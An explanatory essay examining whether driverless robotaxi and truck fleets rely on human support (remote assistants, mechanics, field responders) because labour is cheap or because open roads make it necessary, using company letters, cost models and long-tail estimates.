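# Whether driverless fleets depend on human support by choice or by necessity

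## What people do for driverless fleets, and two explanations of it

A driverless fleet is a group of vehicles that a company runs on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis carry passengers who book through an app, and driverless trucks haul freight. In each vehicle, an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replaces the driver, steers, brakes and makes the driving decisions in real time. The fleet's human support is the work that people still do for it around the clock. They advise the ADS over a data link, keep its maps current, charge, clean and repair the vehicles, and fetch the ones that get stuck.

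SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Commercial driverless fleets run at Level 4, which means the automated driving system (ADS) needs no human to drive or stand by as a fallback as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, a stated set of limits on place, weather and road type. A robotaxi's domain might cover the streets of one city in any weather except snow. A Level 5 vehicle would have no such limits.

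A Level 4 vehicle must also respond when it cannot or should not go on, for example because a sensor has failed or water covers the road. It then seeks a minimal risk condition, which *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash. A typical example is a truck parked on the shoulder. Stopping there removes most of the danger, but a passenger still has to get home, and somebody may have to collect the vehicle.

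Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the clear leader in the United States. It had just over 3,000 cars in February 2026. By October it had roughly 4,000, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), which cites a report by the news site Semafor. Unnamed people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. As of September, the cars worked in 15 cities and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News, 2026). Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone, according to state utilities regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

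### A robotaxi's day

The day begins at a depot, where workers plug the car in and clean it. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) found in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, a study of taxi work, that these service technicians also start up the software and download the data the car has gathered. Mechanics repair the sensors and computers as well as the ordinary parts of the car. The company behind the ADS doesn't have to employ any of these workers. Sriram reported in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that the ride-hailing company Lyft maintains, charges and cleans Waymo's cars in Nashville and earns a fee for each car available for work.

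Many robotaxis carry a prior map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals. Map staff work on it before the car moves, for example by revising it when a city repaints a junction. For changes that last hours rather than months, staff in an operations centre can mark an avoidance area for the whole fleet to stay out of. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) describe such centres in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, after visiting two of them for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

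On the road, the ADS drives, but a remote worker may still speak to passengers. One person Kaplan and colleagues interviewed was in a robotaxi when another rider forgot her seat belt. A remote worker came on the line and told her she had to buckle up before the ride would resume.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives roadworks with an odd pattern of cones as a typical case for a remote assistant. The automated driving system (ADS) sends the assistant a question about which lane the cones close. The assistant looks at live feeds from the outside cameras, rewinds them if necessary, checks a 3D picture of what the ADS has detected, and answers. In harder cases the assistant can request a particular lane or propose a path. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps working from its own information, and by Waymo's account it resolves the great majority of these situations without help. Some requests have little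 to do with driving, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean.

If another car runs into the robotaxi, the case goes to Waymo's Event Response Team, senior staff in the United States who deal with the police and the rider, collect the data that regulators want and arrange a tow. If the robotaxi has only stopped and cannot resume by itself, a roadside crew drives out and retrieves it by hand. Sending people to move, repair or tow a vehicle is called field response. Kaplan and colleagues found that many field responders used to be safety drivers, who sat behind the wheel while companies were still testing the automated driving system. Field responders' callouts range from flat tyres to crashes.

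### A truck's day

Freight requires additional people at both ends of the trip. Loaders fill the trailer and secure the cargo. Someone fuels the tractor and couples it to the trailer, and an inspector checks the brakes, tyres, lights and load before the truck leaves. In ordinary trucking the driver does much of this work, so a company that removes the driver needs other people to do it.

Driverless trucks on the highway receive support similar to that given to robotaxis. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how the trucking company Aurora supports its driverless fleet, but does not give the number of trucks. Aurora's remote assistance specialists work in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh, covering day and night in 12-hour shifts. A truck that meets an unusual road closure alerts them. A specialist replies with information or advice, much as a dispatcher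 would to a human driver, and the truck's automated driving system acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

Speed makes it harder to help driverless trucks than driverless taxis. Developers have told Rudin and colleagues that their vehicles are fully stopped when they request help, receive it and act on it. Stopping causes a short delay on a city street, but a truck that stops suddenly on a highway to request help creates a danger. Rudin and colleagues therefore want operators to plan for helping vehicles while they are moving.

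When a driverless truck breaks down, a technician has to go to the roadside, because no remote worker can do that job. People also unload the trailer at its destination. Aurora has helped a Dallas training group set up an apprenticeship in diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair. Rudin and colleagues point out that an operations centre may be far from the roads it serves, and that it complements local recovery and maintenance teams rather than replacing them.

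### Advising a vehicle and driving it

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the ADS information or advice, but the ADS keeps driving and may reject the input. In remote driving, the person directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration. Wolf and colleagues, engineers mostly at the Technical University of Munich, add a third form, remote intervention, in which the operator overrides the ADS with a single command, such as to halt safely or set off again, but does not drive. The law can treat these forms differently. When Wolf and colleagues wrote, Germany allowed remote support but still prohibited remote driving.

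Rudin and colleagues divide remote assistance into approval, input and request. If a delivery van blocks the lane, the ADS may propose one or more ways around it for the assistant to pick or confirm, which is an approval, or the assistant may draw the way around, which is an input. The assistant initiates a request, asking the vehicle to stop, change its destination or keep out of an area. Requests overlap with remote intervention, since Rudin's team classifies an order to pull over and stop as a request, while Wolf's classifies it as an intervention. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes work at the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai that is close to approval. When an ambulance comes up behind and the ADS proposes to move aside, an assistant judges whether the plan is sound, and the car carries it out.

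Much of what the public knows about these powers in America comes from a set of letters. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that all seven described their arrangements but none would disclose how often its vehicles get help.

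Six of the companies wrote that their remote staff advise but do not drive. Interiano added that Aurora's system cannot accept remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. In Waymo's letter, however, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, disclosed a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

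Tesla goes further by letting its remote operators give advice, change the car's path and issue commands such as a short nudge forward or back. In Tesla's letter, Karen Steakley wrote that they may also take direct control after every other option has failed. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph and the ADS must grant access; they can then drive it at up to 10 mph. She explained that this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Tesla thus uses remote driving in place of some field response, and human work can shift from one job to another in this way without any of it disappearing.

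Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, disputes the line that the other companies draw. He agrees that nobody overseas is steering American robotaxis with a computer wheel. But in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* he argues that a person who tells the car whether a light is red, or whether it may pass a stopped school bus, is doing part of the driving task. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* has a separate category for such work, "Decide & Approve", in which the person augments the perception or planning of a machine that otherwise runs itself.

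One incident supports Koopman. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The ADS was in control throughout, as Waymo maintains it always is, and could reject bad advice, but it followed this advice. Koopman's way of counting seems better for judging how far a fleet depends on people, because a vehicle depends on them whenever it needs a human judgement to proceed, regardless of who turns the wheel afterwards.

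### What became of the taxi driver's job

In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) studied what happens to the other tasks in a taxi service when the driving is automated. Most forecasts of automation and jobs focus on whether a machine will take over an occupation's main task. The researchers treated the taxi service as one system of roles and tasks, and used government occupation data, direct observation, interviews and archival records. They found that automating the driving rebundles tasks across the whole service in three patterns, which they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding.

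For their 2023 paper, the team took 11 rides in a public robotaxi service in the summer of 2022, interviewed 13 experts who together covered six companies, and drew on two earlier ethnographies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. They then listed who does what.

| Task | Early taxi company | Robotaxi service, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Vehicle |
| Cleaning, refuelling, start-up | Driver | Service technician |
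| Answering riders' questions | Driver | Tele-assistant and app |
| Helping riders inside the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Dealing with incidents | Driver | Field support agent |
| Taking the fare | Driver | App |
| Matching cars to riders | Dispatcher | App |
| Monitoring and advising the car remotely | No such task | Tele-assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

The old driver's job is a clear case of distributing, since technicians, field agents, remote staff and software now share its tasks. The tele-assistant's job looks like consolidating, because it combines talking to riders with advising the ADS. Advising the ADS is also work that no taxi company had before, and it exists to support the automation, as the word scaffolding suggests. Nobody in the car now helps a disabled passenger or calms a quarrel, so that part of the driver's job has disappeared. The table also simplifies what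 happened in practice, since some of the companies still employed human dispatchers to spread cars around a city.

Kaplan and colleagues (2023) did not estimate how many jobs are created or lost. A list of roles also cannot show whether a company could do without those roles.

### Two explanations and a way to test them

According to the cheap-labour explanation, companies use people because they are cheap and available. For example, a company hires a worker to plug in a cable because the worker costs less than a robot, even though engineers could build the robot. According to the necessity explanation, open roads and freight keep producing work that only people can do. The main support for this explanation is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common.

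Kaplan and colleagues used both explanations in 2023, for different jobs. They wrote that companies will weigh the cost of automating more of the cleaning and charging against the cost of paying someone to do it. One interviewee wondered whether a fairly inexpensive kit could drive each car to its charger, through the car wash and back to its parking spot. They judged remote assistance "unlikely to ever be fully eliminated", because roads are complex and edge cases inevitable, though each assistant might come to cover more vehicles. Koopman makes a broader case for necessity in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*. He predicts that, without a major innovation in autonomous driving, even an acceptably safe robotaxi will sometimes get stuck in a situation it cannot handle, and that people will have to resolve these situations for the foreseeable future.

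We can distinguish the two explanations by imagining that human labour became enormously expensive. Let H(w) be the hours of human support per thousand miles that the most economical fleet would use if an hour of labour cost w and only known methods were available. Under either explanation, H falls as w rises, because more expensive labour makes more automation worth buying. H falls toward zero if fleets use people only because their labour is cheap, but levels off at some amount R above zero if people are necessary. R, the residual need, is the human support that would remain however much a firm spent on removing it with known methods.

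The test works only if the service stays the same throughout, because a company could otherwise cut its support hours by leaving the difficult streets or parking the fleet whenever it rains. The count also has to include every kind of support, since a company that has remote staff drive its stuck cars instead of sending roadside crews still needs people to do that work.

A fall in requests for help is consistent with both explanations, which differ on how far requests can eventually fall. McNamara wrote that improvements to Waymo's ADS have materially reduced its requests for help per mile, and expects further reductions. A fleet can also have a small R and still depend on people. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million driverless miles a week in early 2026, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that one hour of human work in every 10,000 miles proved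 impossible to remove. That would come to 400 hours a week, or ten full-time jobs. The wages would be a very small part of Waymo's costs, but the service would still rely on those ten people.

Legal duty is a third possible source of dependence. An interviewee told Kaplan and colleagues that some cities require robotaxi companies to keep a hotline for first responders, with a person ready to answer at all times. A company must have someone in that role however good its software or high its wage bill, so a legal duty can look like a residual need in staffing figures. But a city council could abolish the duty without any advance in technology. Other rules affect support less directly. For instance, Zoox trains its remote staff to standards set by California's motor vehicle department, which makes each assistant more expensive but does not by itself require a company to have one.

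Whether an existing fleet could run without people today is a separate question from whether somebody could build a fleet that does. In their letters, Aurora and Waymo both claim that their vehicles can bring themselves to a safe stop if remote staff do not answer or the connection fails. Motional writes that its vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition if remote staff cannot resolve a problem, and that the company may send someone out to it. Without people, these fleets might come to rest safely, but stranded vehicles would stay where they were and the rest would soon need charging. A fleet designed differently might still be able to run without people. Companies with assistants on call and mechanics at the depot have had little reason to build one, so their present staffing is weak evidence of what engineers could achieve if they had to.

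## The case that firms use people because they are cheap

Kyle Vogt put the cheap-labour explanation bluntly when he was chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In 2022 a Reuters reporter asked him whether he could see a point at which Cruise should remove its remote supervisors. "Well, my question would be, 'Why?'" he replied, in Carrier Management's (2022) version of the story. Vogt said he could give customers peace of mind because a person was always there to help, and he didn't know why he would ever want to get rid of that.

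A year later Vogt made the argument about money, in response to a New York Times report that Cruise's workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. In a Hacker News comment that appears in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, he wrote that the cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, low enough that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further". He added that the cars often sent a request before they were certain to need help, and that many requests only asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Vogt had good reason to make the requests sound routine, because California had just taken away Cruise's permits to run cars with nobody aboard, after a collision that injured a pedestrian. Still, if help costs so little, a sensible company wouldn't work much harder to reduce it.

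Some outside observers agree with him. Brad Templeton, who writes about driverless cars, argues in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that a few requests an hour do not hurt a robotaxi's commercial viability. Miller (2026) defends remote assistance as good design in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, noting that nobody thinks taxi drivers can't drive because they radio dispatchers, or truckers because they call fleet managers.

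*AI Behind the Wheel*, Leah Kaplan's dissertation, gives some support to Vogt's point about peace of mind. In October 2021 she surveyed 1,694 people in the Washington, D.C. region about hypothetical trips. On average, they would pay extra for an autonomous service only if it came with an attendant on board. This suggests that human support can be part of what a company sells, so a company might keep it even if its automated driving system (ADS) never needed advice. However, the survey doesn't show that riders would pay for remote assistants, who would cost far less than an attendant in every car because many cars can share one.

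### Choosing between engineering and help

Suppose that a company spends E dollars a year on engineering to reduce its vehicles' need for remote assistance. The vehicles drive M miles a year and send r requests per mile. Better software needs less help, so r depends on E. Each request takes h hours of staff time, at a wage of w dollars an hour. The company's yearly cost is then:

total cost = E + w·h·r(E)·M

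Engineering has diminishing returns. An early million dollars might teach the ADS to get around parked delivery vans, which it meets every day, while a later million might only prepare it for street parades. The company should keep spending for as long as another dollar of engineering saves more than a dollar of help. It should stop where the two are equal:

−w·h·M·r′(E) = 1

Here r′(E) is the change in requests per mile from one more dollar of engineering, and it is negative because engineering reduces requests. If w or M rises, each dollar of engineering saves more money, so the company spends more on it and ends up with a lower r. If labour is cheap or the fleet is small, the company spends less. Either way, it usually stops with some requests remaining, even if enough engineering could remove them all, because the last ones cost more to remove than to answer.

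The same logic applies to replacing drivers. The consultancy BCG forecasts that robotaxis will arrive much later in emerging economies, perhaps becoming viable there only after 2040, and gives low driver wages as one reason. It also cites less developed infrastructure, so wages may explain only part of the delay.

The hours per request, h, must include the time assistants spend waiting, because the company pays for that too. Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars on the road. If each car got help 2 to 4 percent of the time, an assistant was busy for about 30 to 80 percent of a shift. Vogt said Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet to cope with local bursts of requests. Fast answers also require spare staff, and Cruise claimed to answer more than 98 percent of requests within three seconds.

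A larger fleet needs fewer spare assistants per car. If requests arrive independently and an average of four cars need help at once, the number typically varies by about two, or half the average. If the average is 100, it typically varies by about ten, or a tenth of the average. Vogt therefore expected a larger Cruise fleet to need fewer assistants per car. The advantage is smaller when a single event, such as a big concert, causes many cars to need help at the same time.

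An assistant's answer can also improve the software, so help and engineering are not pure substitutes. Samuel Wempe of Motional wrote in his letter to Senator Markey that paths people have reviewed can become training data for the ADS, with the aim of reducing the need for assistance. A company that did without assistants too early would lose this data, so it may be worth paying for more help in a fleet's first years than the equation implies.

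### What remote assistance costs Waymo

Waymo doesn't publish h or r, but its other figures are enough to calculate their product. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026. They supported 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

A week has 168 hours, so 70 agents on duty at all times work 11,760 hours. Dividing 4 million miles by 11,760 gives about 340 miles per agent-hour, or 10.6 seconds of staffed time per mile and 1.8 minutes per ride. The time agents spend answering requests must be shorter, since they also wait for them. Keeping the 70 places filled would take almost 300 people working 40 hours a week each.

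The cost depends on what Waymo pays. The table shows it for three assumed hourly costs.

| Assumed cost of an agent-hour | Per mile | Per ride | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 cents | 29 cents | $6.1 million |
| $20 | 6 cents | 59 cents | $12.2 million |
| $40 | 12 cents | $1.18 | $24.5 million |

The hourly cost should cover more than the wage, because a company also pays for supervisors, training and breaks. Assistants at May Mobility, for example, work for 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes. If the company pays them for the whole shift, the breaks add about 12 percent to the cost of each working hour.

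Remote assistance at six cents a mile costs very little compared with the rest of a robotaxi's operation. BCG reports that average operating costs in some markets exceed $8 per kilometre, or almost $13 a mile. It expects fares to fall to around 80 cents per kilometre, or $1.29 a mile, once operators reach full scale. Even then, six cents would be less than 5 percent of the fare.

The same figures give an idea of how much engineering Waymo could justify. Suppose a programme costs $10 million a year and halves the hours of remote assistance without making the service worse. At $20 an hour and the February 2026 fleet size, it would save only $6.1 million a year, so Waymo should turn it down. It would break even if an agent-hour cost about $33, or if the fleet grew to about 4,900 cars with the hourly cost and the amount of help per car unchanged. At the 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly wants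 by the end of 2027, it would save about $41 million a year. Fleet growth could therefore make the programme worthwhile in less than two years, even if wages and technology stayed the same.

Cruise's fleet was small when Vogt wrote that further optimisation would bring no huge cost benefit, and his remark applies only to a fleet of that size. A much larger fleet whose cars needed help as often would have a much larger bill, and so more reason to optimise further. If firms use people because they are cheap, requests per mile should therefore fall as fleets grow, though a fall would fit the necessity explanation too.

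### Requests from cars that could go on alone

Ryan McNamara wrote in Waymo's letter to Senator Markey that a car contacts remote assistance when more context may help, "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed". He called this a helpful safety redundancy.

Asking for unnecessary help makes sense if the help is cheap enough. At $20 an hour, 30 seconds of an agent's attention costs about 17 cents. Suppose a wrong choice would leave the car stuck, and sending a crew to recover it costs $300. If the ADS has a 99.9 percent chance of choosing correctly, going ahead without asking has an expected cost of 30 cents, so asking is cheaper if the agent can reliably spot the mistake. At $100 an hour, the same question would cost 83 cents, and the car should go ahead without asking.

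The number of requests therefore depends partly on how much confidence a company requires before its cars proceed alone. Waymo could reduce requests immediately by requiring less confidence, without improving its technology, if it accepted more mistakes and delays. The cheap-labour explanation is clearly right for any request that a car can safely do without, because Waymo is paying for a second opinion it could give up.

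McNamara did not disclose what share of requests are of this kind. The ADS may also be just as confident when it misreads a scene as when it reads one correctly, and a second opinion is most valuable when the ADS is confident but wrong. Some of what Waymo calls redundancy might therefore compensate for a weakness in the ADS. To find out, Waymo would have to compare what its cars planned to do with what the agents advised, and check how often the agents prevented a mistake.

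### Agents in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines. The arrangement became a political controversy on February 4, 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some agents worked there. Miller reports that Senator Edward Markey called it "completely unacceptable" on grounds of safety and national security. Markey also objected to the loss of American jobs. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes him contrasting the replacement of taxis by Uber or Lyft with jobs that "just go completely overseas".

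Waymo can hire agents as far away as the Philippines because they give advice while the ADS drives, so a short delay in the connection matters much less than it would if they were steering. McNamara put the typical one-way delay at about 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 milliseconds from American centres. Waymo oversees the Philippine agents through outside vendors. They need a local driving licence, a clean record and upper-intermediate English, and they train in American road rules. The Event Response Team handles more complex work from the United States.

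Wages are an obvious motive for this division of labour. If an agent-hour cost $30 in the United States and $10 in the Philippines, the average would be the $20 in the example above. Moving all the work to the United States would then raise Waymo's yearly bill from $12.2 million to $18.3 million. Cheaper assistants, represented by a lower w in the cost equation, also give a company less reason to build software that can do without them.

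McNamara did not mention wages, however. He wrote that Waymo wants a mix of local and international staff for round-the-clock operations that match its global scale. It has two centres in the United States and two in the Philippines, and if one fails, another can take over its work. Time zones are another reason, since a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Arizona runs from noon to 9 p.m. in Manila. So Waymo could have opened centres in the Philippines without caring much about pay. Those centres are good evidence that agents can do routine assistance from almost anywhere, but only suggestive evidence that cost decided where Waymo put them.

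The six other companies that answered Markey are evidently not looking for the lowest possible wage. All of them keep the assistants for their American vehicles in the United States. Interiano wrote that Aurora's specialists can receive bonuses and company shares, and May Mobility strongly prefers applicants with a bachelor's degree in a relevant field.

Their hiring still fits the cheap-labour explanation, because the total bill matters more than the hourly rate. Keeping five assistants on duty around the clock at $50 an hour would cost $2.2 million a year. That wouldn't pay for much engineering, so a company with a small fleet could find even well-paid assistants far cheaper than the alternative. Waymo has more to gain from paying less per hour because its fleet is much larger.

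### The rest of the staff

McNamara described the 70 remote assistance agents as a relatively small portion of the staff who support Waymo's fleet. The others include mechanics, electricians, security guards, facilities managers, service specialists who prepare the cars, and professional drivers who validate the technology in the cities Waymo serves. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Fortune (2026) that humans "are still rotating those tires and working on those vehicles". Waymo funds scholarships for American technicians and has helped Bronx Community College create an automotive technology programme.

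The most detailed estimate of all this work comes from Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. They built bottom-up cost models of traditional taxi and robotaxi services, using documents, their own observations of robotaxis, and interviews with 27 experts in operations and regulation. They found that costs are highly sensitive to a key staffing assumption, the number of vehicles each worker covers, when that number is low, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly.

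In a model by Kaplan and colleagues, replacing taxis with robotaxis would eliminate 57 to 76 percent of frontline jobs, leaving 24 to 43 of every 100. The remaining jobs would tend to pay more. The researchers conclude that labour remains a significant cost for robotaxis, although robotaxis cost less to operate than traditional taxis.

Few of those jobs are likely to be in remote assistance, based on a rough comparison with taxis. Suppose a taxi driver covers 15 miles per working hour, including time spent waiting for passengers. The taxi then uses 240 seconds of driver labour per mile, while Waymo uses 10.6 seconds of remote assistance. At that rate, Waymo needs four to five remote assistance jobs for every 100 taxi drivers. Most of the 24 to 43 jobs in the model must therefore involve other work, unless Waymo's staffing in 2026 is very different from what the researchers assumed.

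The low cost of remote assistance is little evidence that the other jobs are cheap. Each has its own wage, hours and cost of automation, so each needs its own version of the cost equation. Software that requests help less often doesn't reduce the work of cleaning seats or changing tyres. In 2023 Vogt wrote that he believed the Times' staffing figures for Cruise included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars, and that he expected their work to become more efficient with scale too. Kaplan warned in George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024) that the human labour behind AI is easy to forget. Remote assistance has had so much attention that it can distract from the larger workforce.

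Researchers disagree about whether robotaxis save money. Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019). They concluded that it could compete only if its remote operators earned well below the minimum wage. BCG finds that robotaxis cost more to run today than taxis, contrary to Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston.

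Nunes and Hernandez attributed the gap they found to cars carrying passengers less of the time than manufacturers had assumed. In the 2024 model, too, competitiveness depends most on how fully a company uses its cars and how far they drive each year. This indirectly supports the cheap-labour explanation. Engineers are scarce, and a company may gain more from having them keep its cars busy than from having them cut the cost of remote assistance by a few cents per mile. It would then keep using people even if it knew how to replace them at a modest profit.

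### Low cost and the ability to do without people

The cost equation shows why a company might keep people it could replace, but it doesn't show that the company could replace them. Suppose two automated driving systems each send ten requests for help per 1,000 miles, and another $10 million a year would reduce either system's rate to eight. With much more spending, one system could eventually reach zero, while the other could never get below five. A company deciding whether to spend the next $10 million would make the same choice with either system, so outsiders who saw only its budget and staffing could not tell which one it had.

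The second system has a residual need, as defined in the previous section, and the first does not. The stopping rule depends on how quickly requests fall near the current level of spending, but the residual need depends on what happens at levels that no profitable company would choose. We can therefore learn very little about the residual need from ordinary business decisions.

Vogt's answer in 2022 also leaves open whether Cruise needed remote staff or chose to keep them. He said that he would not want to remove them, which Reuters described as Cruise's first acknowledgement of a long-term need for them, but a company may want to keep staff it could do without. Miller defends remote assistance as both a choice and a necessity. He compares it to sensible coordination with a dispatcher, which a driver could often manage without, but he also argues that waiting for an ADS that can handle every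 rare case would mean waiting forever.

Zoox shows how a fleet can depend on cheap help. Christopher Nalevanko wrote in the company's letter to Markey that Zoox monitors its remote assistants' workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more assistants, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders.

A better test would compare operators that offer the same service but pay very different amounts for labour. The seven American companies can't provide this comparison, because they differ in technology and fleet size and won't disclose how often their vehicles get human help. Operators in places where labour is very expensive, such as remote mines, have had a stronger reason to find out how much human support they can do without.

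## The case that open roads and freight require people

Philip Koopman thinks the robotaxi industry has already conceded that it needs people. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that companies spent tens of billions of dollars preparing their vehicles for unusual situations, found that there were too many to catch, and turned to remote assistants for the common sense their software lacked. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he does not expect robotaxis to do without people this decade, or probably the next. He accepts that money matters, since a company can profit as long as supervision costs less than it saves by removing the drivers. But he thinks companies would need remote staff at any price, and that the low cost only explains how they can afford them.

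Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, told Physics Today in *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026) that no car is truly self-driving, because remote operators are "babysitting" them all. That describes present practice, which a company might follow for convenience. Those who argue that human support is necessary must also explain why the work cannot go away, and they give three reasons. New situations keep arising on the road, people there give directions and make demands that a vehicle has to deal with, and freight includes work other than driving. A company could solve any one of these problems and still face the other two.

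### Ordinary things in new combinations

Koopman calls a situation an edge case if an automated driving system's training data contains few or no examples of it. The objects in the situation may all be familiar. If a person at a junction is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go on. But if a worker at roadworks is holding the same sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the car's correct behaviour depends on how they relate to each other.

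An ADS that recognises 1,000 kinds of ordinary thing could meet about 500,000 different pairs of them and 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations would make no difference to its driving, but even a tiny fraction of them would be a lot to learn. Local customs add more situations, such as the chairs that people in some cities put out to reserve a parking space. Koopman concludes that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) likewise describes the long tail as a seemingly endless supply of low-probability events.

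Koopman weakens his case by adding that, equipment faults aside, any mistake an automated vehicle makes is by definition an edge case. By that definition, the claim that edge cases will never run out means little more than that vehicles will keep making mistakes. We can test the long-tail argument only by counting kinds of situation without first looking at which ones the ADS gets wrong.

In a talk titled *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagined two worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal only 1 percent of them, and fixing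 all of those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

The two vehicles have the same record when testing starts, but the same amount of testing makes one safe and leaves the other almost unchanged. Koopman's reasoning about danger also applies to a vehicle that stops safely and requests help.

### Estimating what a fleet has not yet seen

A company can find out which of these worlds it is closer to by using a method that the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula for the chance that the next event belongs to a kind nobody has seen before:

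chance of a new kind ≈ K₁ / n

Here n is the number of events so far, and K₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose staff sort 10,000 requests for help into kinds and find that 300 kinds have come up only once. The chance that the next request will be of a new kind is then about 3 percent.

This works because each request can be compared with the other 9,999. If none of them is of the same kind, the request would have been new to a company that had seen only those. This is true of exactly the 300 requests whose kinds occur once. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses the term "missing" mass for the total probability of everything not yet observed.

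The missing mass is very different in Koopman's two worlds. A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises in each. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind has occurred several times, so K₁ is close to zero, and so is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so that chance is 99 percent.

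The estimate tends to be too low on real data. *Forking* (2026) tested it on text by predicting how often a short run of words would continue in a way not found in the training data. Its predictions were 86 to 94 percent of the true rate. One reason is that the method assumes independent events, but events in both text and traffic depend on one another. When San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped all over the city at once and waited for their remote operators, Cummings told Physics Today.

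The method also assumes that the world stays the same and that a company can use everything it has seen. Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) warned in a mailing-list message that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. A single example of a situation may also not be enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times, which means more of the road counts as unfamiliar.

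### How slowly the unseen part shrinks

The long-tail argument depends on how fast new kinds of event become rarer as a fleet gains experience. If the frequencies follow a power law, the j-th most common kind occurs in proportion to j^(−1/a), with a between 0 and 1. A larger value of a means a heavier tail. After n events, the number of different kinds seen grows as n^a, so the rate of new kinds per event falls as n^(a−1).

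| | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of new kinds after 100 times the experience | 10% of the old rate | 40% of the old rate |
| Experience needed to halve the rate | 4 times | 32 times |
| Experience needed to cut the rate to a tenth | 100 times | 100,000 times |

A company can make good progress by driving more if a is 0.5, but if a is 0.8, a company with a year's experience would need to run the same fleet for 100,000 years to make new kinds ten times rarer.

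The value of a for public roads is an open question, and so is whether a power law fits them at all. On a slide in his 2018 talk, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a kind of power law describes the random variation in how people and automated vehicles drive, especially at the extremes. That makes heavy tails on the road more plausible, but it does not establish how many kinds of situation there are.

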